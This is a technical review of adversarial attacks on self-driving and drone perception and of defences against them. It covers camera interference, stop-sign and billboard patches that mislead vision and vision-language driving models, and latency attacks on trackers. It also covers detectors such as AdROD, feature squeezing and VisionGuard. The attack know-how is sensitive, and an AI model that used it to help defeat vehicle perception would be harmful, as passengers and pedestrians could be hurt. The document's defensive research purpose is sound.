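The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty. The penalty starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction: by a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles on the way scores 36. Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.24. These are the scores under attack:

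| Attack | TransFuser, every frame | TransFuser, every 4th | TransFuser, every 11th | Interfuser, every frame | Interfuser, every 4th | Interfuser, every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.47 | 26.13 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, up to 4 levels | 23.4 | 1.13 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, up to 8 levels | 5.44 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Interference, low | 12.96 | 12.96 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
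| Interference, medium | 69.89 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Interference, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Under continuous blur, TransFuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Interfuser had two collisions, ran one red light and got stuck after 9%, straying about 5 metres from the lane centre on average. Both failed even though their other sensors were intact, so a network trained to combine camera and lidar may still be unable to drive without a usable camera image.

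TransFuser scored 0.26 under strong interference because it left its lane and got stuck after covering about 3 metres of the route. It committed no infraction in that run. Getting stuck is bad for traffic, but much less serious than 11 collisions.

Some of the other scores are odd. Five of the 36 attacked runs scored at least as high as the unattacked run of the same system. Interfuser finished the route in 16 of its 18 attacked runs but ran out of time in the unattacked run, because, according to Sahu and colleagues, it kept making needless precautionary stops. The attacks may have suppressed some of those stops, or the unattacked run may have happened to be slow. For TransFuser, medium and strong interference on every fourth frame did not lower its score, while weak interference at the same frequency lowered it by 87 points. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether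 the strips happen to cover something important.

### What one route can show

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator has some randomness and that a slight change in steering at one step can alter what the surrounding traffic does for the rest of the run. Both are reasons to repeat each run, but the paper gives a single score per setting.

The route comes from the Longest6 benchmark. *TransFuser* (2022), which introduced it, reports that driving systems trained to imitate an expert vary in performance with the random seed used in training. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) accounts for this by training each system three times and evaluating each trained version three times. With this procedure, an improved TransFuser averaged 69 on Longest6, and an ensemble of such networks reached 73, a record at the time. Good systems therefore lose about 30 points on this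 benchmark without an attack, and TransFuser's perfect unattacked score came from an easy route or a lucky run. A single collision with another vehicle lowers a score from 100 to 60, so any of the scores in the 60s and 70s in the table could have occurred without an attack.

The collapse under continuous blur is far too large to be due to chance. But the blur lasted for the whole route, and to sustain it, a real attacker would have to keep a loudspeaker within range of the car for more than a kilometre.

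There is suggestive evidence that brief attacks impair driving. All six TransFuser runs with an attack on every eleventh frame scored 60 or less. Across both systems and all intervals, 29 of the 36 attacked runs included at least one infraction, and neither of the two unattacked runs did. A dozen more unattacked runs would have been easy to add and would have shown how often these systems hit something without an attack.

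### Trackers and stop signs

Modular systems have a tracker between the detector and the planner, and Wang and colleagues (2023) used simulations to test how well it compensates for missed detections. They filmed printed stop signs with adversarial patterns, measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance, and made a simulated car detect the sign at the same rates. The attacks hid the sign in between 5% and 71% of frames on average, but none of the five pairings of attack and detector caused a stop-sign violation in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The tracker had always picked up the sign before the car came within braking distance.

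This is good support for the case against screening, although the attacks were weaker than the 71% suggests. That figure is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLO v2, could not find a clean sign either. Between 5 and 10 metres, the attack hid the sign in only 10% of frames.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion and braking. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so when the car moves at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is s pixels wide is proportional to 1/s². A sign appears 50 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears 100 pixels wide. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for all sizes equally. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes by how often they occur and left out distances at which the car could no longer brake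 in time.

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLO v5, it rose from 0% to 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. The researchers also varied the braking force and the tracker's settings, including one tracker that drops an object only after 40 consecutive misses. The redesigned attack caused violations in about 98% of these runs, compared with 18% for the original. The attackers knew the detector's weights, which few real attackers would know.

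Tracking gave pedestrians much less protection. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from the detector. Even the original pattern led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in about 82%.

The simulation also decided separately for each frame whether the detector missed the object. Some trackers drop an object after six misses in a row, and at a 60% miss rate, the simulation gives any six consecutive frames about a 5% chance of all being misses. Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so a real tracker would probably lose the object more often than the simulated one.

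### Commercial cars that remember signs

In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues tested four car models sold in the United States against three published methods for hiding traffic signs. They computed each pattern on two public detectors and tried the results on every sign type that each car could recognise, which made 30 combinations with three trials each. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar detectors.

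The researchers drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine, so the results give little evidence about higher speeds or bad light. Their estimate that the findings cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the country in 2023 is generous, because it includes all the cars sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

They suspected that the cars' memory for signs was a major reason for the failures. To test for it, they showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign in every trial. Suppose that such a car has m chances to store a sign as it approaches, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability x. Then

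chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of planting a fake one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If x is 50% and there are five chances, an attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and plants a fake one 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues reassessed the three hiding methods with a version of these formulas that accounts for speed and distance, assuming the attacker knows the detector's weights. Average success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% per frame to 7%, 45% and 5% for the whole approach. One of these methods can also produce fake signs, with a calculated success rate of 88%, or 64% when the pattern had to transfer to an unfamiliar detector. The formulas treat each chance as independent, but a pattern that works at 20 metres probably also works at 15, so the true gap between hiding and planting is likely smaller.

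The attacks on commercial cars probably failed mainly because they transferred poorly from public detectors to the cars' own software. Memory is a weaker explanation, since the only car model without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the only model that any attack fooled had it.

The memory protects real signs, because the car needs to detect a sign correctly only once to store it. It also prolongs the effect of fake signs, since a misreading that lasts a second can stay in the system until the car has passed the spot. Checking an image before its contents enter the memory is therefore more useful in such a car than in one without a memory. However, the success rates for fake signs are calculated, since the tests on commercial cars covered only attacks that hide real signs.

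A map of permanent signs would give much the same protection against attacks that hide them. Neither a map nor a memory of signs helps with a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### Attacks that last for seconds

The claim that a vehicle absorbs single errors matters less if the errors come in long runs. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving systems built on vision-language models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, with adversarial patches on advertising panels in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian crosses, and a patch on a bus shelter is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car travels at 85 km/h next to a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend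 turning right, into the barrier. The attackers could query a model but could not see its weights, and each patch took about 6,000 queries.

With a patch, the models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of the sampled frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. The longest run of wrong answers averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 samples, taken half a second apart, so these runs lasted more than three seconds on average. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring three to five frames to agree would not help.

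The conclusion seems right for the crosswalk, but the highway durations are slightly too long for the setup described. At a constant 85 km/h, a car covers the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible in about 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for seven samples, but the reported averages are 7.4 for Dolphins and 7.8 for LeapVAD. Either the car slowed down or the sampling was more frequent than described. The study also counts recommendations rather than collisions, so it is unclear how many of these errors would have made the car hit the barrier.

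Seeing the danger did not always prevent the wrong decision. Under attack, LeapVAD's description mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, but it recommended accelerating in 68.4%. In at least 17% of frames, then, it must have done both. (The mentions come from a keyword search, which might also count a phrase such as "no pedestrians".)

*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a much longer attack. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays patches that steer it along a different route, choosing each patch to suit the next stretch of road. In simulation, the car reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 pairs of original and false routes. The attacker's vehicle obeys traffic lights and stop signs, and manoeuvres so that the victim does too, so the attack would hardly affect a driving score based on collisions and red lights.

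### A check that starts when a sign vanishes

A vehicle could also run a monitor that needs little compute all the time, and a more demanding check only when something looks wrong. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that can run on every frame or only after such an alert. It generates up to ten variants of an object detector for each frame. A small network turns random numbers into changes to the detector's weights, and the same random numbers determine how to shuffle the pixels within small blocks of the image. Each variant has learned to detect objects in images shuffled in its own way. A patch that fools the original detector is unlikely to fool all the variants, and the attacker cannot know the random numbers in advance.

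In the first mode, all ten variants run on every frame. On an embedded computer of a type used in robots, this cut the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. The second mode only tracks known objects. Objects normally shrink as they drive away or slide out at the edge of the view, but an object under attack tends to vanish abruptly. If it stays missing for three frames, the system runs the variants one after another until one finds it. Without an attack, this mode adds about 3% to computing time, and during an attack the system averaged 13.9 frames a second.

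Wu and colleagues drove a camera along a restricted private road towards a stop sign with a printed patch on it. The undefended detector detected the sign without trouble from 20 to 12 metres away, but missed it in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4. With AdROD, the average miss rate was 2.5% in the permanent mode and 5.8% in the on-demand mode. A commercial car that stores the signs it detects would probably have stored this one before the patch had any effect.

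In a separate test, an outside team used a different camera to record a patched sign from a vehicle moving at 20 km/h. AdROD did less well on those recordings. It failed in 22% to 35% of frames, while the undefended detector failed in 72% to 76%.

The closed-loop test used CARLA with OpenCDA, a research driving system, at 20 frames a second. The simulated car began to brake only after detecting the stop sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. This rule keeps the car from braking for a sign falsely detected in a single frame. It also helps an attacker hide a real sign, because the car ignores isolated detections and has fewer frames in which to detect the sign at higher speeds.

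Without a patch, the car always stopped before the line at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patch, the undefended car did rapidly worse as its speed increased. Matching the patch's brightness to its surroundings weakens the attack, but at 40 km/h the undefended car still missed more than half of its stops when the patch was a somewhat closer match than the standard one, and more than 10% when the brightness matched fully. Both modes of AdROD prevented all missed stops up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h the car still missed none in the permanent mode, but it occasionally missed one in the on-demand mode, which had too few frames to detect that the sign had vanished.

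These results counter the objection that the driving system compensates for errors, at least for a car with this stopping rule and no memory. They also make constant checking look less necessary at low speeds. But the on-demand mode starts only when a previously detected object disappears, so it misses a patch that hides a sign from the start. Neither mode deals with fake objects, which are the more promising attack on a car that remembers signs.

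### Whether attacks are too rare to matter

These experiments show what a capable attacker could do under test conditions, but they cannot measure how often people attack vehicles on public roads. Wang and colleagues used an empty car park, Wu and colleagues used a private road and recordings from a security challenge, and the rest of the driving took place in simulators.

Even a reliable count of known incidents would be hard to interpret, because a car without a detector is unlikely to save the images needed to tell an attack from an ordinary perception error. If attacks really are rare, false alarms would vastly outnumber true ones and cause many needless stops for passengers.

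The rarity of attacks is a weaker objection to a detector that also catches accidental faults, such as a dirty lens. In Sahu and colleagues' test, blur made both driving systems unsafe. A car needs to detect that its camera is unreliable whether or not someone caused the problem deliberately.

### Whether to check every frame

A detector doesn't need to check every image to catch a long attack, because patches displayed for several minutes appear in thousands of frames. Brief attacks are easier to miss. Suppose an attacker alters every eleventh frame at 20 frames a second, and a detector saves computing time by checking one frame a second. The detector will check an altered frame only once every 220 frames, or 11 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels almost 150 metres in that time. So the case for checking every frame depends on how much harm brief attacks do. The evidence of that harm comes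 from the noisier part of Sahu and colleagues' experiment and from a calculation of the risk from fake signs that stay in memory.

The advantage of leaving the driving network unchanged is better supported. Wu and colleagues also tested the alternative, retraining an object detector on attacked stop signs. Three types of patch that had hidden stop signs in 70% to 85% of images succeeded in 15% to 19% after retraining. Patches on cars, which the retraining had not covered, still succeeded in 50% to 61%, and the accuracy score on clean images fell from 56.2% to 53.9%. A separate attack detector avoids that loss of accuracy, but it may well also be weak against unfamiliar attacks if its developers train it on known ones, as Sahu and colleagues did.

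Sahu and colleagues propose that an alarm could trigger a safe halt or hand over to a backup controller with prepared actions, such as parking. They leave this fallback to future work, and tested their detector on recorded images without connecting it to the steering or brakes. AdROD did improve driving in a closed loop, but it did this by detecting the hidden sign again, so the car didn't need a fallback for untrustworthy images.

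## Where a detector sits and how long it may take

An alarm helps only if the vehicle still has time to respond. The detector's position in the perception pipeline affects how early it can raise an alarm and what information it can use.

### Positions along the pipeline

The earliest convenient place for a detector is between the camera and the first network. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) puts a program there that cuts each frame into small windows, searches for statistically odd ones and suppresses them before the network receives the picture. A detector at this point has every pixel, and whatever it stops never influences the driving. But it has no information about how the network will interpret the picture, so it can't distinguish a patch that makes the network miss a cyclist from a harmless, garish poster. It also misses anything that happens later, such as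 malware altering pixels after the check.

Once the object detector has drawn its boxes, software can crop each one from the frame and pass it to the screening program. Each crop shows one object with one label, as most research on classifiers assumes. Screening at this stage can stop a wrong label before it reaches the tracker, but it cannot help against a patch that hides an object, because an object that the object detector misses produces no crop.

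A detector beside the network reads the network's features or softmax output, so it can catch an attack that looks ordinary in the pixels but has an unusual effect inside the network. *TERMon* (2026) proposes a hardware monitor that flags suspicious runs of the network one by one. The monitor has one chance to catch a single adversarial image, but a lasting fault, such as corrupted weights, gives it many chances, and it can add up the flags over a window. The design assumes that nobody tampers with the features on their way to the monitor. A detector in this position also needs access to the network's internals, which a carmaker that buys its perception software may not have.

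A detector placed after the tracker can use each object's history to detect that a car has vanished in the middle of the road. By then, the suspect frames have changed the tracks. The detector can stop the planner from relying on those tracks, but it can't detect that an object is missing if the object never had a track.

An end-to-end driving system may offer none of these places to attach a detector, so Sahu and colleagues put theirs outside the system, where it reads only camera frames. Such a detector can reject the image or override the driving commands, but it can't withdraw a single object or correct a single label. It also can't determine whether the driving network would have handled the image correctly anyway, and in some of Sahu and colleagues' runs coloured strips did no measurable harm.

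### Frames with many objects

Some detectors of adversarial images, such as the one by Kantaros and colleagues, run the network on a slightly altered copy of the image and check whether the output changes. The comparison is easy for a classifier because both softmax outputs cover the same labels. It is harder for an object detector because the two outputs may differ in the number of boxes as well as in their positions, labels and scores. Some earlier work avoided this problem by assuming one box per image, but street scenes usually contain several objects.

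*Weighted Average Precision* (Chai, Lu and Velipasalar, Syracuse University, 2021) explains why mean average precision, the usual accuracy score for object detectors, is poorly suited to detecting adversarial images. It counts every box equally, and even a harmless change to a clean picture tends to disturb the boxes of small objects. A clean frame with a dozen distant cars could therefore look like an attack.

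Their own measure treats the boxes from the original frame as if they were correct. It pairs each one with a box from the altered frame if the labels agree and the two overlap enough. The distance between the two answers is then a weighted average of four terms:

D = (w₁·D_paired + w₂·D_new + w₃·D_lost + w₄·D_count) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

D_paired grows with the area by which paired boxes differ and with the difference in their scores. D_new and D_lost grow with the areas and scores of boxes that appear in only one of the answers. The function F(m) = m/(m + α) is applied to the areas to reduce the influence of small boxes. If α were 2,000 pixels, a box of 20 by 20 pixels would get a value of 0.17 and a box of 200 by 200 a value of 0.95. Small objects still have some influence through D_count, the share of boxes without a partner, because it ignores size.

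The method then brings in the tracker. Chai and colleagues argue that an attack has to succeed in several consecutive frames to mislead a tracker, so their detector raises an alarm only if D exceeds its threshold in three frames in a row. They tested it on the Berkeley Deep Drive videos with YOLO v3 and five types of digital attack, and altered the frames by reducing their bit depth. These are the ranges of accuracy over the five attacks:

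| Measure of change | One frame | Three frames |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 68.3–71.3% | 84.2–93.4% |
| Mean overlap of boxes | 71.0–72.8% | 89.8–94.6% |
| Weighted average precision | 71.9–73.2% | 91.2–97.6% |

On single frames, the new measure beats mean box overlap by less than one percentage point for every attack. The three-frame rule adds between 18 and 25 points, so most of the improvement comes from waiting for more frames. Some of the gain may also come from a change in the task, because only an attack that lasts for three frames counts as an attack in that test.

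Waiting for several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms but also misses more attacks. If a detector wrongly flags 28% of clean frames, catches 72% of attacked frames, and makes independent errors, it will wrongly flag three clean frames in a row only 2% of the time, but it will catch three attacked frames in a row only 37% of the time. The threshold for flagging a frame has to be lower to compensate.

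The rule may not suit every vehicle. An attacker who alters every fourth frame never triggers it. Chai and colleagues can accept that because a tracker should compensate for such errors. But an end-to-end system may have no tracker, and a car that stores the signs it reads can keep a single misreading.

### Combining many monitors

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, describe a way to combine monitors from several positions. They list the ways each module and each output can fail, such as missing an obstacle, misplacing it by more than 2.5 metres or misclassifying it. They then draw a diagnostic graph with these failures on one side and the available tests on the other, and a line connects each test to every failure it covers.

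If the camera and the lidar report different obstacles, one of them is probably wrong, but the test can't tell which. If the camera also disagrees with the radar, while lidar and radar agree, the camera is the likely culprit. An algorithm extends this reasoning to the whole graph and searches for the set of failures that best explains all the results. In the probabilistic version, a test reacts to failure i with probability dᵢ if the failure is present and with probability aᵢ if it is absent:

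P(test passes) = product of (1 − dᵢ) over present failures × product of (1 − aᵢ) over absent ones

Suppose d is 90% and a is 5% for both sensors. The test then passes 90% of the time if both work, 9.5% if one has failed and 1% if both have. The 1% figure is too low when both sensors miss the same obstacle, because their reports then agree and the test passes.

A detector of adversarial images would fit into the graph as a test for one failure of the camera network. Antonante and colleagues already treat detectors of unfamiliar inputs this way.

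They tested the method on version 7 of Baidu's Apollo in a driving simulator, with scenes such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. Every 0.3 seconds, the method ran 18 tests, three for each of the six pairs among lidar, radar, camera and the fused result. The best algorithm correctly classified 93.3% of the possible failures as present or absent, while a simple rule that always attributes the fault to the less reliable sensor scored 92.4%. On whether anything was wrong at all, simple rules scored 89.1% and the algorithm 76.7%. The graph is therefore more useful for deciding which part to distrust than for detecting that something is wrong.

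In another scene, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it, but the radar detected it and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped for a while because the deer left the radar's field of view and neither the camera nor the lidar detected it.

These tests covered faults, not attacks, and the method's guarantees may be weaker against attacks. With perfect tests, the Apollo graph can always identify up to five simultaneous failures. That number drops to three if a test may pass when everything it covers has failed, and to zero if a test may pass whenever any failure is present. An attacker who knows the tests would aim for that last case. Some tasks also can't be cross-checked with other sensors. For example, lidar and radar can't confirm the colour of a traffic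 light.

### Fifty milliseconds per frame

At 20 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. A car at 15 metres per second (34 mph) moves 0.75 metres in that time. If a detector needs five frames to decide, the car travels 3.75 metres before it does. *TrackShield* (2026) gives 33 to 100 milliseconds per frame as a common budget for camera perception, which object detection, tracking and any screening have to share. If detection and tracking take 35 of 50 milliseconds, 15 remain for screening.

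There is no universal deadline. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that an acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and how the controller works, among other things. For a car that has to stop, the distance it needs after the first attacked frame is roughly

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the time until the alarm and a the braking deceleration. At 15 metres per second and 6 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 18.75 metres, and a five-frame decision brings the total to 22.5. A car that used YOLO v2, which almost never found Wang and colleagues' stop sign from beyond 20 metres, would have less than two frames to spare.

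A system can also keep up with the frame rate and still react late. *FlyPose* (2026) describes a large drone whose onboard computer processes each picture in about 20 milliseconds, easily fast enough for 25 frames a second. But the pictures reach the computer about 300 milliseconds after the event they show. At 15 metres per second, that delay adds another 4.5 metres of travel, which a faster detector can't reduce.

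A detector that runs in real time may still take a while to detect an attack. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) treats the time to an alarm as random, because a statistical detector has to collect enough data and some attacks take longer to show than others. A safety calculation therefore has to account for slow detections, not just the average detection time.

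### Holding frames or withdrawing trust later

The safest arrangement holds each frame until the detector has cleared it. If screening takes 10 milliseconds, every result arrives 10 milliseconds later, even when there is no attack. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 15 centimetres in that time, which seems acceptable. During an 80-millisecond check it travels 1.2 metres, and unless it can check several frames at once, screening also falls behind the camera.

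The vehicle can instead send each frame to the detector and the driving network at the same time. If the detector finishes first, it adds no delay. This works only if the two don't compete for the same processor. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) measured the time saved by overlapping steps on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for drones and robots. Preparing the image on the main processor took 16.17 milliseconds, running the network on the graphics processor took 13.20, and the final filtering took 2.67, for a total of 32.04 in sequence. Running part of the network during the preparation reduced the total to 27.17. The saving was under 5 milliseconds because the rest of the network had to wait for the preparation to finish.

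PatchBlock also runs on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the driving network, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that this preserves throughput. But because PatchBlock changes the image, the network can't start on a frame until PatchBlock has finished. PatchBlock must therefore work on one frame while the network processes the previous one, which can maintain the frame rate but still delays each frame.

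If the detector flags a frame after the network has processed it, the vehicle has to undo the frame's effects. Chai and colleagues suggest rolling back to the Kalman filter's predictions. The software has to keep a copy of the tracks from before the suspect frames, restore it and move each object forward at its last known speed. Over five frames the error should be small, since a pedestrian walks less than half a metre in a quarter of a second. A car that stores signs would also have to record which frames each entry came from, so that it can delete the entries from suspect frames.

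Motion is harder to undo. A quarter of a second of needless braking at 6 metres per second squared slows the car by 1.5 metres per second, which is unpleasant but usually recoverable, whereas a swerve may not be. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) shows how to calculate a cautious limit on how long a system can remain under an undetected attack and still be safe. A vehicle that screens images in parallel needs the same kind of limit, although the paper's example is a set of four water tanks and it leaves detection delays to future work.

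For cars that store signs, it seems sensible to let the planner use a new sign at once but to store the sign only after the detector has cleared it. The check would then delay only storage, where a single bad frame does lasting damage.

### A second pass through the network

Detectors that compare answers to an original and an altered picture, as Chai and colleagues' does, have to run the network at least twice. On a powerful car computer that may be acceptable. Drones have less room, as measurements in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) make clear. The paper takes 20 frames a second as the usual minimum for a drone that flies below 30 km/h. The table converts its frame rates into times and doubles them for a second pass:

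| Network | Computer | One pass | Two passes | Frames per second with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAF-YOLOv10 | Jetson Orin Nano | 41.2 ms | 82.4 ms | 12 |
| YOLO11n | Jetson Orin Nano | 26.8 ms | 53.6 ms | 19 |
| YOLOv5n | Jetson Orin Nano | 24.1 ms | 48.2 ms | 21 |
| LAF-YOLOv10 | Jetson AGX Orin | 15.3 ms | 30.6 ms | 33 |

On the smaller computer, only YOLOv5n leaves time for a second pass, and its accuracy score is 4.4 points below LAF-YOLOv10's. The designer of a small drone may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that leaves time for a check. Power is also limited, since LAF-YOLOv10 already draws 11.4 of the 15 watts the computer is designed for. The larger computer solves the timing problem for drones that can carry and power it. The drone in *FlyPose* can lift a 15 kg payload.

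Memory limits defences that need additional networks. Wu and colleagues calculated that a standard network for generating variants of YOLO-small would need 635 million weights, 88 times as many as YOLO-small. They reduced this to about 10 million by generating small corrections to the existing weights instead of new sets.

### Attacks that slow perception down

An attacker can also use up the time budget by slowing the object detector. Many object detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, and a filter called non-maximum suppression keeps the best one and deletes the rest. The filter compares boxes with each other, so its work can grow with the square of their number. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) exploits this with a single pattern that adds phantom objects to any frame. The object detector still finds the real objects, so a monitor that checks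 only for those would miss the attack.

The danger from this attack now looks limited. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports an independent evaluation, EVADE, of four such attacks on 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes. EVADE also concluded that they could not produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when the filter runs on a graphics processor. It based that conclusion on timing curves for artificial boxes and did not run every attack on every platform.

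Trackers are a better target because they compare every new detection with every existing track, and a phantom can stay in the list for many frames after it has disappeared from the picture. According to the survey, an attack called SlowTrack raised the average number of tracks on a Jetson AGX Orin from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. In simulation with Apollo, it led to crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. *SlowPerception* (2024) does something similar with a projector, and the survey reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds and a collision rate of 97%, also in simulated driving.

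Newer detectors such as YOLOv10 and YOLO26 don't use the filter, but an attack can still slow the tracker. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. With the tracker ByteTrack and changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, detection and tracking together took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as normal and missed no 33-millisecond deadlines. With a different tracker and changes of up to 32 levels, they took 13.54 times as long and missed every deadline. The attackers knew the detector's weights and altered the digital image, so the smaller slowdown is probably closer to what a faint attack could achieve. But the measurements exclude image preparation, and a system with less time to spare would miss deadlines sooner.

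*TrackShield* limits the tracker's work by capping both the tracks and the detections that enter each matching step. Capping only the boxes that leave the detector is not enough, because tracks accumulate. If the detector produces 300 boxes per frame and each is kept for 30 frames, there could be 9,000 tracks. In TrackFlood's test, a similar cap largely restored normal speed but also discarded some real detections from clean frames, which on a crowded street might include a pedestrian.

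Attackers can overload the screening step. In one TrackFlood example, the number of objects detected in a frame rose from 7 to 40. A detector that spends 2 milliseconds screening each cropped object would then need 80 milliseconds instead of 14, and miss its deadline. Checks that start on demand have a related weakness, because an attacker who makes phantom objects appear and vanish could probably keep Wu and colleagues' slower mode running. A detector that does a fixed amount of work on each whole frame avoids both problems.

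## Detectors that transform the image and compare the answers

A detector can run the vehicle's existing network on both the original image and a slightly altered copy, then compare the answers. Networks usually still recognise a stop sign after mild compression or blurring, as people do. An adversarial change is often more fragile because it relies on many pixel values working together, so a small alteration may disrupt it and change the network's answer sharply.

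### Squeezing out unneeded detail

Xu, Evans and Qi presented the best-known early version of this idea in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They argue that images contain far more detail than a network needs. Each pixel in an ordinary colour image can be any of about 16 million colours, and this spare detail gives an attacker more ways to alter the image. Their "squeezer" removes some of it.

One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels. To keep i bits per colour, it scales each value to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. This rounding can remove an attacker's small change to a pixel, but it can also enlarge it. With 4 bits, levels 150 and 152 (out of 255) both become 153, so a change of two levels disappears. But 127 and 129 are on either side of a rounding boundary and become 119 and 136, so a change of two levels grows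 to 17.

Rounding does little against an attack that changes a few pixels a lot. A median filter handles such attacks better because it replaces each value with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated odd pixels. Xu and colleagues also used non-local means, a filter that averages similar-looking areas from a wider part of the image.

They compare the two answers by adding up the differences between the softmax outputs:

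score = |g₁(x) − g₁(x′)| + |g₂(x) − g₂(x′)| + … , with one term for each label

Here g(x) is the softmax output for the original picture x, and x′ is the squeezed copy. The score runs from 0, when the two outputs are identical, to 2, when the model is completely certain of a different label for each picture. With several squeezers, the detector takes the largest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean pictures, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it.

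The hard part is deciding how much to squeeze. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, reducing every pixel to black or white hardly affects a clean picture, so the threshold could be as low as 0.0005, and this squeezer alone caught 90.3% of successful attacks. On the tiny colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same squeezer damaged so many clean pictures that the threshold had to rise to 1.9997, almost the maximum, and the detector caught only 1.3% of successful attacks.

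Gentler combinations did much better. These are the results of the best one for each collection (ImageNet consists of larger photographs with 1,000 possible labels):

| Collection | Successful attacks flagged | Clean pictures flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 94.2% |

The researchers chose these combinations after comparing the performance of several, so the figures are probably a little optimistic. The averages also obscure large differences between attacks. The detector most often missed images made with the fast gradient method, which needed the least computation of the attacks tested. It caught only 20.8% of the successful ones on CIFAR-10 and 43.4% on ImageNet. It caught at least 91% of successful images made with the Carlini-Wagner method, which takes far longer to compute and searches for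 a very small change. Xu and colleagues suspect that the fast gradient method makes changes too large for their mild squeezers to undo.

### VisionGuard step by step

*Feature Squeezing* mentions the Kullback-Leibler divergence as another way to compare two lists of probabilities. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) uses it to compare a network's outputs before and after a change such as a horizontal flip, looking for ordinary errors as well as attacks. Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) then used it in *VisionGuard*, a detector built at the University of Pennsylvania for uses that include autonomous cars.

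VisionGuard runs the classifier on the image x and keeps the softmax output g(x). It transforms x into x′, runs the classifier again and gets g(x′). The divergence between two lists of probabilities p and q is

D(p, q) = Σ p_c · ln(p_c / q_c), summed over all labels c

and VisionGuard's score is

J = min( D(g(x), g(x′)), D(g(x′), g(x)) )

The divergence depends on the order of the two lists. VisionGuard takes the smaller of the two values, so it flags an image only if the divergence reaches the threshold in both orders.

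Suppose that a classifier looks at a stop sign with stickers on it and gives "speed limit" 80%, "stop" 15% and "yield" 5%. After the detector brightens the picture, the answer is 30%, 65% and 5%. Then

D(g(x), g(x′)) = 0.80·ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15·ln(0.15/0.65) + 0.05·ln(1) = 0.785 − 0.220 + 0 = 0.565

D(g(x′), g(x)) = 0.30·ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.65·ln(0.65/0.15) + 0.05·ln(1) = −0.294 + 0.953 + 0 = 0.659

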